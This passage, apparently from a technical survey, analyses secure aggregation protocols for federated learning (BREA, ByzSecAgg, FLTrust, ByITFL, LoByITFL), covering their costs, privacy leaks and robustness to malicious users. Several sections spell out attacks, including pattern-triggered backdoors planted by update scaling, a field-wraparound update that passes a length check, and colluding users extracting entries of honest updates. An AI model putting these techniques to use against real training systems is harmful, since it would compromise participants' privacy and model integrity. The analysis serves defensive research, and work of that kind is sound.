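Dropouts also increase storage. If everyone will respond, each user can combine its pieces in advance into one 4-megabyte mask per iteration. If some users may drop out, each must keep the shares of different masks separate until it knows who has uploaded, which takes about 16 megabytes per iteration in LightSecAgg and 404 in the layered scheme.

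Sending keys in advance suits a fixed group better than a changing population of phones. Both 2026 papers assume that every user is present when the keys go out, but the operator of a phone network rarely knows even a day ahead which devices will take part. Storing unused keys is also a risk, because if an attacker copies them from more than T devices, the guarantee no longer covers the iterations those keys were meant for.

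Full flexibility is practical for the ten hospitals. With T = 3 and 2.5-megabyte updates, the layered scheme requires each hospital to send 22.5 gigabytes of key material per thousand iterations, compared with 3.2 gigabytes if all ten must respond. A courier could deliver the 22.5 gigabytes on memory sticks, with 2.5 gigabytes for each of the other nine hospitals. The server could then remove the masks even if any six hospitals failed to answer.

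## BREA and ByzSecAgg: checking for malicious users and what the checks leak

Every protocol so far assumes that users send genuine updates. A Byzantine user may send anything, whether because of an attack or a faulty device, and a single huge vector can ruin the sum. Servers usually defend against this by comparing the updates and discarding outliers. Secure aggregation prevents this comparison because the server receives only masked updates, and a masked malicious update looks as random as a masked honest one.

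The BREA and ByzSecAgg protocols have users compare updates using secret shares. The server learns the distance between every two updates, uses these distances to exclude outliers, and then learns the sum of the remaining updates.

### Choosing updates by distance

Both protocols build on Krum, a selection rule that tolerates B Byzantine users if N > 2B + 2. The server scores each update by summing its squared distances to the N − B − 2 closest other updates, then picks the update with the lowest score.

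Suppose five users send the numbers 2, 3, 5, 9 and 40, and one of them may be Byzantine. Krum scores each number by summing its squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The scores are 10, 5, 13, 52 and 2,186, so Krum picks 3, which has the lowest. If the user who sent 40 is Byzantine, the four honest numbers average 4.75, while a plain average of all five is 11.8.

Krum outputs a single user's update, which the server must not see. Both protocols therefore use multi-Krum, which adds up the m updates with the lowest scores, where m < N − 2B − 2.

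### BREA

*Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (So, Güler and Avestimehr, 2020) starts from the scheme in the first section's three-user example, in which users give each other Shamir shares of their updates.

A Byzantine user could hand out shares that don't lie on a single polynomial, so that different groups of users would reconstruct different updates. To prevent this, each user publishes a commitment to every coefficient of its polynomial. A commitment to a value is a number that should be hiding, meaning that nobody can work out the value from it, and binding, meaning that the user can't later claim to have committed to a different one.

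BREA's commitment to a value is a public number raised to the power of that value. For example, if the public number is 2 and the arithmetic is modulo 23, the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps, which matches a field of 11 elements. In the first section, user 1 shared its update 3 with the line 3 + 4x. Its commitments to 3 and 4 are 2³ = 8 and 2⁴ = 16. User 3 receives the share 4 and checks that 2⁴ equals 8 × 16³ modulo 23. Both sides are 16, so the share is on the line. If user 1 had sent 5 instead, the left side would have been 9, and user 3 would have rejected the share.

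For every pair of updates, each user then subtracts its share of one from its share of the other and sends the server the squared length of the difference. The users' results for a given pair lie on a polynomial whose value at zero is the squared distance between the two updates. This polynomial has degree 2T because squaring doubles the degree T of the polynomials used for sharing.

Any 2T + 1 correct results determine this polynomial, but some users may drop out and Byzantine users may send false results. The server uses Reed–Solomon decoding, which finds the only polynomial that fits enough of the results. Each dropout requires one extra user and each false result requires two, so the protocol needs at least 2T + 1 + D + 2B users to tolerate D dropouts and B Byzantine users. With 100 users, 20 dropouts and 10 Byzantine users, the collusion threshold can be at most 29. LightSecAgg, which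 is designed for users who all follow the protocol, allows a threshold of up to 79 with the same number of users and dropouts.

The server runs multi-Krum on the distances and announces which users it has selected. Every user adds up its shares of the selected users' updates and sends the total to the server, which decodes the sum of the updates. A server that selected only one user would learn that user's update. To prevent this, So and colleagues suggest agreeing beforehand on m, the number of users to select, so that honest users can refuse if the list is too short.

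So and colleagues tested BREA on handwritten digits with 40 users, 12 of them Byzantine. It trained about as well as ordinary federated averaging did without attackers, while ordinary averaging diverged when they were present. However, the attackers sent uniformly random vectors, which are easy to spot. The convergence proof also assumes that all honest users draw their data from the same distribution. A hospital with unusual patients may send an update far from the others, and Krum can't distinguish it from an attacker's.

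### What multiplied shares reveal

When users multiply shares, the server can learn more than the intended result. Suppose T = 1, and two users' updates differ by the vector (3, 4). The users' shares of this difference lie on a line with a random slope, say (1, 2), so the share at x is (3 + x, 4 + 2x). Its squared length is

(3 + x)² + (4 + 2x)² = 25 + 22x + 5x²

The server needs only the 25, but it reconstructs the whole polynomial. The 22 is twice the inner product of the vector and its randomness (the sum of the products of matching entries), and the 5 is the squared length of the randomness. In a fresh sharing of 25, the other coefficients would be random numbers unrelated to the vector.

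Xia, Hofmeister and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning Without Privacy Compromises*, warn that the server may gain extra knowledge from such a polynomial. In this example, 22 and 5 do not help a server working alone. Rotating the vector and its randomness together leaves all three numbers unchanged, so every vector of squared length 25 fits them equally well.

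The extra coefficients do help a server that colludes with user 1, who holds the share (4, 6). If the unknown vector is (a, b), its randomness must be (4 − a, 6 − b), which the server knows has a squared length of 5. Together with a² + b² = 25, this gives 2a + 3b = 18. Twelve integer vectors have a squared length of 25, but only (3, 4) satisfies this equation.

In general, a coalition of the server and T users obtains T linear equations about the difference between each pair of honest updates. That is little information if an update has a million entries, but it is more than the pairwise distances. No proof in the BREA paper covers this leak, and the paper explicitly leaves collusion between the server and users out of scope.

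Re-randomisation removes the extra information by replacing the unwanted coefficients with fresh random ones. In the simplest method, the two users whose updates are being compared each share a random noise polynomial whose constant term is zero. In a field of 101 elements, suppose their polynomials add up to 60x + 33x². Every user adds its value of this noise to the squared length it computed from its share, and the server reconstructs 25 + 82x + 38x². The 25 is unchanged, and the other two coefficients are now uniformly random. User 1 can subtract its own noise value, but this only gives the 52 it had already computed.

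Xia and colleagues use a different method, in which each user secret-shares its result among the others. In the example, users 1, 2 and 3 hold 52, 89 and 136, and the value at zero is 3 × 52 − 3 × 89 + 136 = 25. Each user shares its number with fresh random coefficients, then combines the new shares it holds using the weights 3, −3 and 1. The results are shares of 25 on a new random line. This also reduces the degree from 2 to 1, but it takes another round of sharing.

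### What ByzSecAgg changes

*ByzSecAgg*, by Jahani-Nezhad, Maddah-Ali and Caire, adds the noise polynomials and also uses ramp sharing with K pieces, so each share is only 1/K as long as the update.

Ramp sharing makes the distance harder to compute. If K = 2, the vector (3, 4) becomes the polynomial 3 + 4x, leaving out the random terms. Its square is 9 + 24x + 16x², and the squared length, 9 + 16, is spread over two coefficients. Each user therefore shares its update a second time with the pieces in reverse order, as 4 + 3x. The product is

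(3 + 4x)(4 + 3x) = 12 + 25x + 12x²

and the squared length is now a single coefficient. The 12 is the product of the two pieces, which the server must not learn, so the noise polynomials cover every coefficient except the 25. The other users check against the same commitments that both sharings contain the same pieces.

In an earlier version of the paper, Jahani-Nezhad, Maddah-Ali and Caire (2023) left out the noise when K = 1, so the extra coefficients in BREA remained in that case. The later version includes the noise, which adds N(N − 1) field elements per user, or 9,900 with 100 users.

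The two protocols have these communication costs, counted in field elements:

| | BREA | ByzSecAgg (K > 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Each user sends | Nd + N(N − 1)/2 | 2Nd/K + 3N(N − 1)/2 |
| Server receives | (2B + T + 1)d + (T + B + ½)N(N − 1) | (1 + (2B + T)/K)d + (T + B + K − ½)N(N − 1) |
| Commitments of all users | TNd | N(3K + 4T − 2) |

Take 100 users, an update of a million elements, T = 10, B = 10 and 20 tolerated dropouts. K can then be as high as 20. In update-lengths, the costs are:

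| | BREA | ByzSecAgg (K = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Each user sends | 100 | 10 |
| Server receives | 31.2 | 2.9 |
| Commitments per user | 10 | 0.0001 (98 elements) |

The saving shrinks as the collusion threshold T rises, because K + T can't exceed 30 in this example. At T = 29, K is 1 and a user sends as much as in BREA.

The terms with N(N − 1) come from the distances, and they matter in large groups. With 1,000 users, of whom 100 collude and 100 are Byzantine, the server in BREA receives distance data about 200 times as long as one update, even though each distance is a single number. A variant described by So and colleagues packs many distances into one polynomial, so that this traffic grows with the square of the number of users instead of the cube.

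Measuring communication in update-lengths also leaves out the size of each element. The security of ByzSecAgg's commitments requires a field of about 2²⁵⁶ elements, so each entry takes 32 bytes, although about 43 bits would be enough to compute the distances. In the example, a user sends 320 megabytes per iteration. With the same thresholds, a LightSecAgg user would send about 2.4 update-lengths of 18-bit elements, or 5.5 megabytes, and could send more than half of that before training. In BREA and ByzSecAgg, as in SwiftAgg+, users have to send nearly all of their data after training ends.

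### What the distances reveal

ByzSecAgg's noise hides everything except the pairwise distances, but the server learns all N(N − 1)/2 of them in each iteration. For very short updates, this can be enough to reveal the updates themselves. If three users hold the single numbers 3, 5 and 2, the squared distances are 4, 1 and 9. User 1's number must then lie between the other two, 2 away from user 2's and 1 away from user 3's. If user 1 holds a, the three numbers are either a, a + 2 and a − 1, or a, a − 2 and a + 1. The sum is 10, which gives a = 3 in the first case and no whole number in the second.

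Real updates are much longer. With 100 users and a million weights, the updates contain 100 million numbers in total, and the server learns the 4,950 distances between pairs of updates. These distances determine how the updates lie relative to one another but not the direction in which they point. The server can still see which users have similar updates, and so perhaps similar data, and how these similarities change during training.

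Colluding users make the distances much more informative. Suppose an honest user's update is (3, 4), and two users who collude with the server submit (0, 0) and (1, 0). The squared distances from the honest update are 25 and 20. The first distance minus the second is always one less than twice the honest user's first entry. Here it is 5, so the entry is 3. The same two submissions reveal the first entry of every honest update. In each iteration, T colluding users can learn T − 1 entries of their choice from every honest user's update, even if Krum then excludes the colluding users, because the server learns the distances before it selects anyone.

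Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues prove separately that T colluding users learn nothing about the honest updates and that the server learns only the aggregate and the distances. The proof does not cover a coalition of the server and users. The privacy definition in the 2023 version includes such a coalition, but the theorem there does not.

This leak gives the server a moderately strong defence, but Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues acknowledge that multi-Krum is still vulnerable to more sophisticated attacks, including some that exploit differences between users' data.

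### Why the commitments make privacy computational

BREA's commitments don't protect updates from an attacker with unlimited computing power, because the commitment 8 in the example can only come from 3. To recover the 3, the server would have to find the exponent. This is the discrete logarithm problem, whose difficulty also protects the Diffie–Hellman keys in Google's protocol. An attacker who stored BREA's commitments and later solved this problem could read every update in full.

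BREA is weaker than this assumption suggests, because the entries of an update are small numbers. So and colleagues round to 1,024 steps per unit, so an entry between −1 and 1 has only 2,049 possible values. Anyone can compute the commitments to all 2,049 values and use them to look up each entry of each update, without solving a discrete logarithm. The field in their training experiments was also too small to make discrete logarithms hard to compute. It had 2³² − 5 elements, so computing one takes roughly a hundred thousand multiplications.

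ByzSecAgg commits to a whole piece of an update with a single number, so a table of single entries doesn't help an attacker, who in the example would have to guess 50,000 entries at once. But the commitments contain no randomness, so anyone can test a guess, and an all-zero piece always has the commitment 1. The scheme also needs a trusted authority, or a group of parties acting as one, to generate the public parameters from a secret number. Anyone who knew that number could create two different pieces with the same commitment.

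If someone later solved discrete logarithms, ByzSecAgg's stored commitments would reveal far less than BREA's, though privacy would no longer be perfect. In the example, a user publishes 98 commitments totaling about 3 kilobytes, so they can reveal at most that much information about an update of more than a megabyte.

### Commitments that hide perfectly

No commitment can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding. A perfectly hiding commitment is consistent with every possible value, so a user with unlimited computing power could open it to a different value. Designers can choose which property depends on a hardness assumption.

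Pedersen commitments hide the committed value perfectly. The user raises one public number to the power of the value and another to the power of a random number called the opening, then multiplies the results. Modulo 23, with the public numbers 2 and 3, a commitment to the value 3 with the opening 5 is 2³ × 3⁵ = 12. The value 4 with the opening 9 gives the same commitment, since 2⁴ × 3⁹ is also 12. Each of the 11 possible values fits 12 with exactly one opening, so the commitment reveals nothing about the value, by the same argument as for the one-time pad. To cheat by claiming a different value, a user would have to know which power of 2 gives 3, which is again a discrete logarithm.

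Someone who learns to compute discrete logarithms after a training run has ended can't use stored Pedersen commitments to read that run's updates, or cheat in the run retroactively.

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, September 2026) presents a scheme, based on Pedersen commitments, that lets outsiders check that a server excluded the outliers and averaged the rest. Each user scales its update to length one and publishes a commitment to every entry on a bulletin board where posts can't be edited. The server compares the direction of each update with that of their sum and drops those that differ too much. It then publishes zero-knowledge proofs that it followed these steps, without revealing the updates, which users it dropped, or how many. In tests with six kinds of attack on three datasets, accuracy fell by an average of 2.7 percentage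 points, compared with 4.1 for Krum, even though Krum was given the true number of attackers. The proofs took minutes to create and check, and took up hundreds of megabytes.

Lesaignoux and colleagues say that the scheme provides "unconditional privacy", even against a quantum computer. This holds only against the public and users who don't collude with the server. The server receives every update and every opening in plain form, because they deliberately leave out secure aggregation.

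Their formal theorem is also narrower than the claim, since it considers only adversaries with limited computing power and allows a negligible chance of failure. The commitments are perfectly hiding, but the proofs would also have to reveal nothing to an adversary with unlimited computing power, which the theorem does not require. It further assumes that:

- the hash function used in the proofs behaves like a truly random function;
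- nobody can forge a user's submission, and each user submits only once per iteration;
- the bulletin board gives everyone the same final list of submissions;
- the server does not help a user to submit an update of the wrong length, unless users also prove that their updates have the right length.

Perfectly hiding commitments could also work with secret sharing, which protects updates from the server. ByzSecAgg's users could multiply each commitment by a random factor, as in Pedersen's scheme, and share the openings along with the pieces. This would add little traffic because each commitment covers a whole piece and needs only one opening.

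Users can also check shares without commitments. In the system of Joo and colleagues, intermediate servers secret-share their masked reports among themselves and compare random combinations of the shares, and the cloud corrects wrong shares by decoding. The reports stay perfectly private on the conditions in the second section, provided the cloud does not collude with the intermediate servers. The check only shows that the shares are consistent, so an intermediate server can still report a false vote, and the system can only limit the damage. Xia and colleagues also verify shares without a hardness assumption, and replace Krum with a rule that does not reveal the distances.

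## ByITFL and LoByITFL: perfect privacy with protection against malicious users

In BREA and ByzSecAgg, the server learns the distance between every two updates because these protocols compare the users' updates with one another. ByITFL and LoByITFL, two protocols by Xia and colleagues, compare each user's update with one that the server computes by training on a small dataset of its own. The users compute on secret shares how closely each update matches the server's, and the server receives only an average that gives more weight to closer matches. Neither protocol uses commitments, so neither needs a hardness assumption, as long as the users have private channels.

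### A reference update

The idea comes from FLTrust (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), a defence that offers no privacy. *FLTrust* argued that rules such as Krum fail because the server has no update it can trust. The server therefore collects about 100 clean examples, called the root dataset, and computes a reference update from them in every iteration. Each user's trust score is the cosine of the angle between their update and the reference, which is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. FLTrust replaces negative scores with zero by applying the function ReLU(x) = max(x, 0). The server then rescales every update to the length of the reference and averages them, weighted by trust score.

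Suppose the reference is (3, 4), two honest users send (4, 3) and (0, 10), and a Byzantine user sends (−60, −80). Their cosines with the reference are 0.96, 0.8 and −1, so the scores are 0.96, 0.8 and 0. After each is rescaled to the reference's length, the honest updates are (4, 3) and (0, 5), and their score-weighted average is (2.2, 3.9). A plain average of the three original updates would be (−18.7, −22.3).

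In Cao and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, an attack designed for Krum raised the error rate of a Krum-trained model from 10 to 90 per cent. FLTrust's error rate was 4 per cent under every attack they tried, even when 60 per cent of the users were malicious.

*FoggyTrust* (2026) warns that FLTrust's scores become brittle if the root dataset does not represent the users' data. The scores also reduce an attacker's influence without removing it. In tests with ten users, *Federated Art Chase* (2026) found average scores of 0.38 to 0.43 for honest users and 0.16 to 0.29 for malicious ones, and FLTrust never excluded anyone.

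### Replacing ReLU with a polynomial

Users can add and multiply secret-shared numbers, but ReLU needs to know whether a hidden number is positive. Revealing the answer would tell the server which updates point away from its own. A polynomial consists only of additions and multiplications, so Xia and colleagues first approximated ReLU with a polynomial of degree 6. They later replaced it with one of degree 3, with coefficients rounded here:

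h(x) = 0.469x³ + 0.566x² + 0.186x + 0.014

| Cosine | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| h | −0.076 | 0.003 | 0.014 | 0.077 | 0.307 | 0.765 | 1.234 |

This polynomial gives less weight to updates that agree only weakly with the reference and more to those that agree strongly. It is not designed to match ReLU closely. In *Federated Art Chase*, the best honest user had 2.7 times the weight of the worst malicious one. With the same scores, the ratio under h would be 3.9.

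The weight is slightly negative for some cosines below zero, and a negative weight reverses an update. Xia and colleagues argue that attackers gain nothing from this. An attacker could send an update with cosine −x and have the small negative weight reverse it, but sending the reversed update directly, with cosine x, would give it a larger weight.

Their argument leaves out the denominator of the average. Negative weights make the total weight smaller, so the average can be longer than any of the updates in it. The 2025 versions of both protocols prevent this by rescaling the average to the length of the reference. They also reverse the average if it points away from the reference.

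### Sharing an update that others can compute on

At the start of each ByITFL iteration, the users and the server each scale their update to length 1 and convert it to field elements with precision c. The server broadcasts its update as the reference. Each user then splits its update into m parts and shares them using Lagrange coding.

Lagrange coding stores the parts as values of a polynomial at agreed points. Suppose the parts are 3 and 4 and T = 1. The user finds the polynomial that equals 3 at x = 1, 4 at x = 2 and a random number, say 6, at x = 3. The other users receive its values at other points, such as 9, 13, 18, 24 and 31 at x = 4 to 8. If each squares its value, the results lie on a polynomial of degree 4 that equals 9 at x = 1 and 16 at x = 2, the squares of the two parts. Five results are enough to find this polynomial. ByzSecAgg, which stores the parts as coefficients, needs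 two sharings of every update to do this.

In general, computing a polynomial of degree τ on the shares gives a result of degree τ(m + T − 1). Yu, Li and colleagues (2018) designed the method in *Lagrange Coded Computing* for one party that spreads its own dataset over many workers. Each worker stores and processes only 1/m as much data as in BGW, the classical protocol for computing on secret-shared data. Yu and colleagues also proved that, for functions that are linear in each input, no scheme with linear encoding can tolerate more slow, malicious and colluding workers than this one.

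In federated learning the users do the encoding themselves, so they also have to detect inconsistent shares. Instead of BREA's commitments, ByITFL uses the verifiable sharing from BGW, which hides the secret in a polynomial of two variables. In the first section, user 1 shared its update 3 with the line 3 + 4x, modulo 11. It could instead use

S(x, y) = 3 + 4x + 2y + 5xy

which equals that line at y = 0. User k receives two lines, S(k, y) and S(x, k). User 3 receives 4 + 6y and 9 + 8x, and its share is still 4. User 1 keeps 7 + 7y and 5 + 9x. Both can compute S(3, 1), user 3 from 4 + 6y and user 1 from 5 + 9x, and both get 10. If user 3 had received the line 6 + 6y, with the false share 6, it would have got 1, and the two would have disagreed.

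Every pair of users makes this comparison, and the users settle any complaints in public. The check compares only numbers that both users already hold, so it reveals nothing new to them and doesn't rely on limits to their computing power. It increases traffic because users exchange messages about every shared number.

### Weighting the updates without seeing them

The users next check that everyone scaled their update correctly. Each user computes the squared length of every update on its shares, re-randomises the result and sends it to the server. The server reconstructs the squared lengths and excludes any user whose update has a squared length too far from c².

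If m is greater than 1, each product covers only one part of an update. The users then have to add up the products while they are still secret-shared, or the server would see the length of every part.

To compute the trust scores, the users multiply their shares of each update by the reference, which gives shares of the cosine, and apply h. They then compute shares of the total weight and of the weighted sum of the updates. The server needs only the weighted sum divided by the total weight.

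To hide the sums, every user secret-shares a random number, and nobody knows the total of these numbers, λ. The users multiply both sums by λ, re-randomise the results and send their shares to the server. The server corrects false shares by Reed–Solomon decoding and divides one result by the other, which cancels λ. Joo and colleagues point out that multiplying by a random number cannot hide a zero, but this is harmless here because a zero in the weighted sum also appears as a zero in the average.

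### Testing the privacy proof

The guarantee is I(X ; V | A, C) = 0, as in the first section, with the weighted average as the permitted output A. The proof uses secret sharing and re-randomisation to handle everything in V except the values the server reconstructs, which are the squared length of each update and the two sums multiplied by λ.

The server learns the exact squared lengths, and random rounding makes them depend on the update. Xia and colleagues treat them as uninformative because they all lie in a narrow range around c². With c = 100 and a tolerance of 2 per cent, the server accepts values between 9,800 and 10,200. The update (0.6, 0.8) becomes (60, 80), with a squared length of exactly 10,000. The update (5/13, 12/13) becomes (38.46, 92.31), whose squared length after rounding is 9,908, 9,985, 10,093 or 10,170. All four pass, but a server that sees 9,985 can rule out (0.6,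 0.8). The mutual information is therefore not zero, and the theorem is false as stated.

The leak is small. In the experiments, which use c = 1,024 and the same tolerance, it is at most 15.4 bits per user per iteration, because a squared length that passes can take only 41,943 values. The squared length mostly reveals how evenly the update is spread over the weights, since each entry that falls between two whole numbers adds a little to its expected value.

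This effect can also make the server exclude an honest user. If an update is spread over a million weights, rounding adds about a sixth of a unit per weight, or 167,000 in total, which is 16 per cent of c². For such a model, c has to be about 4,096.

Users could close the leak by adding only four entries to their updates. Every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares, so each user could choose entries that bring its update's squared length up to exactly the upper limit. The server would then see the same squared length from every honest user. The extra entries would be used only for this check.

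The random factor λ also hides less than the proof suggests, because division in a finite field gives another field element instead of a fraction. Suppose the total weight is 4 and the weighted sum is (6, 5) in a field of 101 elements. The true average is (1.5, 1.25), but dividing in the field gives (52, 77). To convert this to real numbers, the server has to look for a small multiplier that makes both entries small modulo 101. It finds 4, because 4 × 52 = 6 and 4 × 77 = 5 modulo 101. The server has now recovered the total weight and the weighted sum, which λ was supposed to hide. If they have a common factor, it recovers them up to that factor.

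This doesn't violate the formula, because the exact quotient is part of A. But it means the permitted output usually includes the total of the trust scores as well as the average update.

A weighted average can also protect a user less than a plain sum does. If the root dataset resembles the data of one user among 40, that user might have a cosine of 0.9 while the other 39 have cosines near 0. The user would then supply 65 per cent of the total weight. A dishonest server could choose its reference to cause this, but Xia and colleagues rule out such manipulation by assuming an honest-but-curious server.

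### A long update that passes the check

A more serious weakness of the length check is that a Byzantine user's very long update can look short, because the server sees its squared length only modulo the field size.

In a field of 101 elements, with c = 10 and the reference (10, 0, 0), suppose a Byzantine user shares the update (10, 50, 5). Its squared length is 100 + 2,500 + 25 = 2,625, which is 100 modulo 101, the value required when c = 10. Its product with the reference is also 100, the value for a perfect match, so it gets the maximum weight. But the update is about five times too long, and its cosine with the reference is about 0.2.

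The attacker can prepare this because the server broadcasts the reference before the users share their updates. In a large field, an attacker who can choose a million entries has much more freedom and can use an update far longer than all the honest ones together. The final rescaling limits the length of the average, but it only restricts the direction to the same side as the reference.

Verifiable sharing doesn't help because the shares are consistent. Users would have to prove that each entry is small, which again requires comparing hidden numbers. None of the attacks in Xia and colleagues' experiments uses this method.

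### LoByITFL: preparing the multiplications in advance

Most of ByITFL's traffic comes from multiplying shares, because each product needs re-randomising with verifiable sharing. *LoByITFL* (Xia, Hofmeister and colleagues, 2024) removes this step by using a trusted third party that distributes random values before training and takes no further part.

The third party gives each user a random mask and gives the other users shares of that mask. To share its update, a user broadcasts the update minus the mask. The others add this public vector to their shares of the mask to obtain shares of the update. A user can't give the others inconsistent shares of its update because the shares of the mask come from the third party.

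For the multiplications, the third party provides Beaver triples, which are shares of two random numbers and their product. Suppose the users want to multiply the hidden numbers 3 and 5 modulo 11, and their triple is 6, 4 and 6 × 4 = 2. They subtract the triple's first two numbers from their own and reveal the differences, 3 − 6 = 8 and 5 − 4 = 1. Each difference is protected by a one-time pad. The product is then

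8 × 1 + 8 × 4 + 1 × 6 + 2 = 48 = 4

which is 15 modulo 11. The differences 8 and 1 are public, so computing this on shares of 4, 6 and 2 takes only additions and multiplications by known numbers:

| | Share of 6 | Share of 4 | Share of 2 | Share of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| User 2 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| User 3 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 8 |

The values in the last column lie on the line 4 + 5x, so any two users can still reconstruct the product. Multiplying the shares directly would have given points on a curve of degree 2. Each triple can be used only once, because reusing it would reuse its one-time pads.

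Byzantine users could still send false results. To let the server detect them, the third party attaches an authentication code αs + β to each share s and gives the secret keys α and β to the server. With α = 7, β = 9 and s = 4, the code is 37, or 4 modulo 11. To claim that the share is 5, a user has to add α to the code. The user's share and code are equally consistent with every possible α, so the chance of guessing it is one in the size of the field. Users can add and scale the codes together with the shares, so the server can check each result they send.

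All the codes use the same α, so one correct guess is enough to forge them all. Xia and colleagues argue that a forger would have to guess separately for every entry of the update, but this mistake makes no practical difference in a field of 100 bits or more.

Like Zhao and Sun's, this third party knows every mask. Every user sees the masked updates, so the third party could unmask them all with the help of any single user, even after training. Xia and colleagues suggest using secure hardware as the third party, which would make privacy depend on that hardware. The server must also keep its keys from Byzantine users, who could otherwise forge codes.

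### How many colluding users each protocol tolerates

Let E be the number of dropouts per iteration. The protocols need

- ByITFL: N ≥ 2B + (τ + 2)(m + T − 1) + E + 1
- LoByITFL: N ≥ B + m + T + E

In ByITFL, applying h raises the degree of the shared polynomials by a factor of τ, and the multiplications by the update and by λ add one more each. As in BREA, each false result also requires two extra users. In LoByITFL the degree never rises, and a user whose code fails the check counts only as missing. With 40 users, 10 of them Byzantine, the largest possible collusion thresholds are:

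| Setting | ByITFL | LoByITFL |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 3, m = 1, no dropouts | 3 | 29 |
| τ = 6, m = 1, no dropouts | 2 | 29 |
| τ = 3, m = 1, 8 dropouts | 2 | 21 |
| τ = 3, m = 2, no dropouts | 2 | 28 |

The first ByITFL paper tested its aggregation rule with 20 Byzantine users out of 40. The protocol could not handle that many, because it needs at least 2B + 1 users, which is 41 when B = 20.

ByITFL's threshold of T = 3 does not protect privacy if the Byzantine users collude. Xia and colleagues count curious and Byzantine users separately, but Byzantine users also receive shares and can pool them. With m = 1, any four shares determine an update, so the ten Byzantine users could read every update in full. Protecting against ten attackers who are both malicious and curious requires T to be at least 10. With T = 10, ByITFL needs 71 users and LoByITFL needs only 21.

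### What each iteration costs

Xia and colleagues compare how the traffic of four protocols grows, ignoring constant factors. The last column applies their formulas to 40 users, a million weights and m = 1:

| | Each user sends (field elements) | Server receives (field elements) | Per user, in update-lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| BREA | dN + N² | dN + N³ | 40 |
| ByzSecAgg | (d/m)N + N² | (d/m)N + N³ | 40 |
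| ByITFL | (d/m)N³ + N⁴ | (d/m)N + N² | 64,000 |
| LoByITFL | (d/m + τ)N | (d/m + τ)N² | 40 |

ByITFL's (d/m)N³ term comes from re-randomising the weighted sum, and its N⁴ term from re-randomising the squared lengths, of which there are N. These figures may be too low. Xia (2024), in *Byzantine-Resilient and Information-Theoretically Private Federated Learning*, notes that a BGW multiplication takes traffic of order N⁴ if everyone is honest, but order N⁶, plus another N⁶ in public broadcasts, if someone cheats. ByITFL's N³ per user matches the honest case, so Byzantine users could greatly increase the communication in an iteration by provoking complaints.

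The field elements are also large, because the field needs at least 2Nd^τ c^(2τ+1) + 1 elements to keep the sums from wrapping around. With c = 4,096 and τ = 3, this means 151 bits per weight, so one update takes about 19 megabytes. An ordinary sum of 40 updates with 16-bit entries would need 22 bits per entry. By these estimates, each ByITFL user would send about 1.2 terabytes per iteration.

LoByITFL's constant factors also matter. For each of the N updates, a user reveals its share of about three full-length masked vectors, with their codes. This comes to about 240 update-lengths, or 4.6 gigabytes, per iteration. Before training, the third party must send each user about 400 update-lengths (7.6 gigabytes) of masks, triples and codes for every iteration, or 7.6 terabytes for a thousand iterations. The server would need about 150 gigabytes of keys per iteration, since every share has its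 own β.

Splitting the updates into parts can reduce all of this. With T = 10, LoByITFL allows m = 20, which would in principle reduce a user's traffic to about 230 megabytes per iteration. With 40 users, 10 of them Byzantine, ByITFL cannot use even m = 2 without lowering its threshold.

In the 2025 paper's theorem on LoByITFL, the users have the heavier computational load, but in its comparison table the server does. The table is right, because users only add and scale shares, while the server has to reconstruct the results.

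### Experiments with ten attackers

Xia and colleagues trained image classifiers with 40 users, 10 of them Byzantine, and a root dataset of 100 examples. They used handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST) and photographs (CIFAR-10). Both protocols compute the same average, so one set of results covers both. The table gives test accuracy in per cent when all users have similar data, with FLTrust first and the polynomial version second:

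| Attack | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain averaging) | 96.2 | 88.6 | 65.9 |
| Label flipping | 93.3 / 94.7 | 87.6 / 88.5 | 60.4 / 53.1 |
| Min-max | 87.6 / 93.1 | 86.5 / 88.7 | 56.3 / 65.6 |
| Tailored to each rule | 90.8 / 92.9 | 87.5 / 88.5 | 62.2 / 65.6 |
| A little is enough | 92.7 / 92.6 | 66.4 / 32.7 | 20.9 / 27.1 |
| Scaling | 93.0 / 93.7 | 87.6 / 89.0 | 65.2 / 68.4 |

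In label flipping, the attackers train on wrong labels. In the min-max attack, they send a harmful update that is no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. The polynomial does at least as well as the exact ReLU function in most cases, so using it instead does little harm.

Both versions withstand the "a little is enough" attack on MNIST, but not on Fashion MNIST or CIFAR-10. In this attack, all attackers shift their updates in the same direction while staying within the normal spread of honest updates. On Fashion MNIST the polynomial version does much worse than FLTrust, although FLTrust's results have a standard deviation of 23 points across runs. When users have dissimilar data, the polynomial version reaches 28.9 per cent on Fashion MNIST and 30.1 per cent on CIFAR-10.

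The scaling attack leaves accuracy almost unchanged because the attackers only want the model to give a label of their choice to any image that contains a certain pattern. They enlarge their updates so that this effect survives averaging. With the polynomial, the model gave the attackers' label to 66.8 per cent of the marked images on MNIST, 99.9 per cent on Fashion MNIST and 95.2 per cent on CIFAR-10. With FLTrust, the rates were 61.7, 99.9 and 92.0 per cent. Rescaling removes the extra length, but the direction of the update still trains the model to respond to the pattern. These results contradict Cao and colleagues' report that FLTrust withstands this attack.

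Xia and colleagues also prove that training converges, but the proof uses only two facts about the final update, that it is as long as the reference and does not point away from it. The theorem would therefore hold if any other rule replaced the polynomial, as long as the same rescaling and reversal followed, even if every user were Byzantine. It also assumes a strongly convex loss function, which neural networks don't have, and that all users draw their data from the same distribution as the root dataset. The bound on the remaining error grows with the square root of the ratio of weights to root examples, so it is very loose for a million weights and 100 examples.

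The rescaling and reversal can even reduce accuracy. Under an attack designed against Krum, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 17.8 per cent with this step and 62.7 per cent without it. Xia and colleagues report the higher figure as their main result, but the convergence theorem covers only the version with the step.

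## Users with unlike data: secret sharing combined with private retrieval

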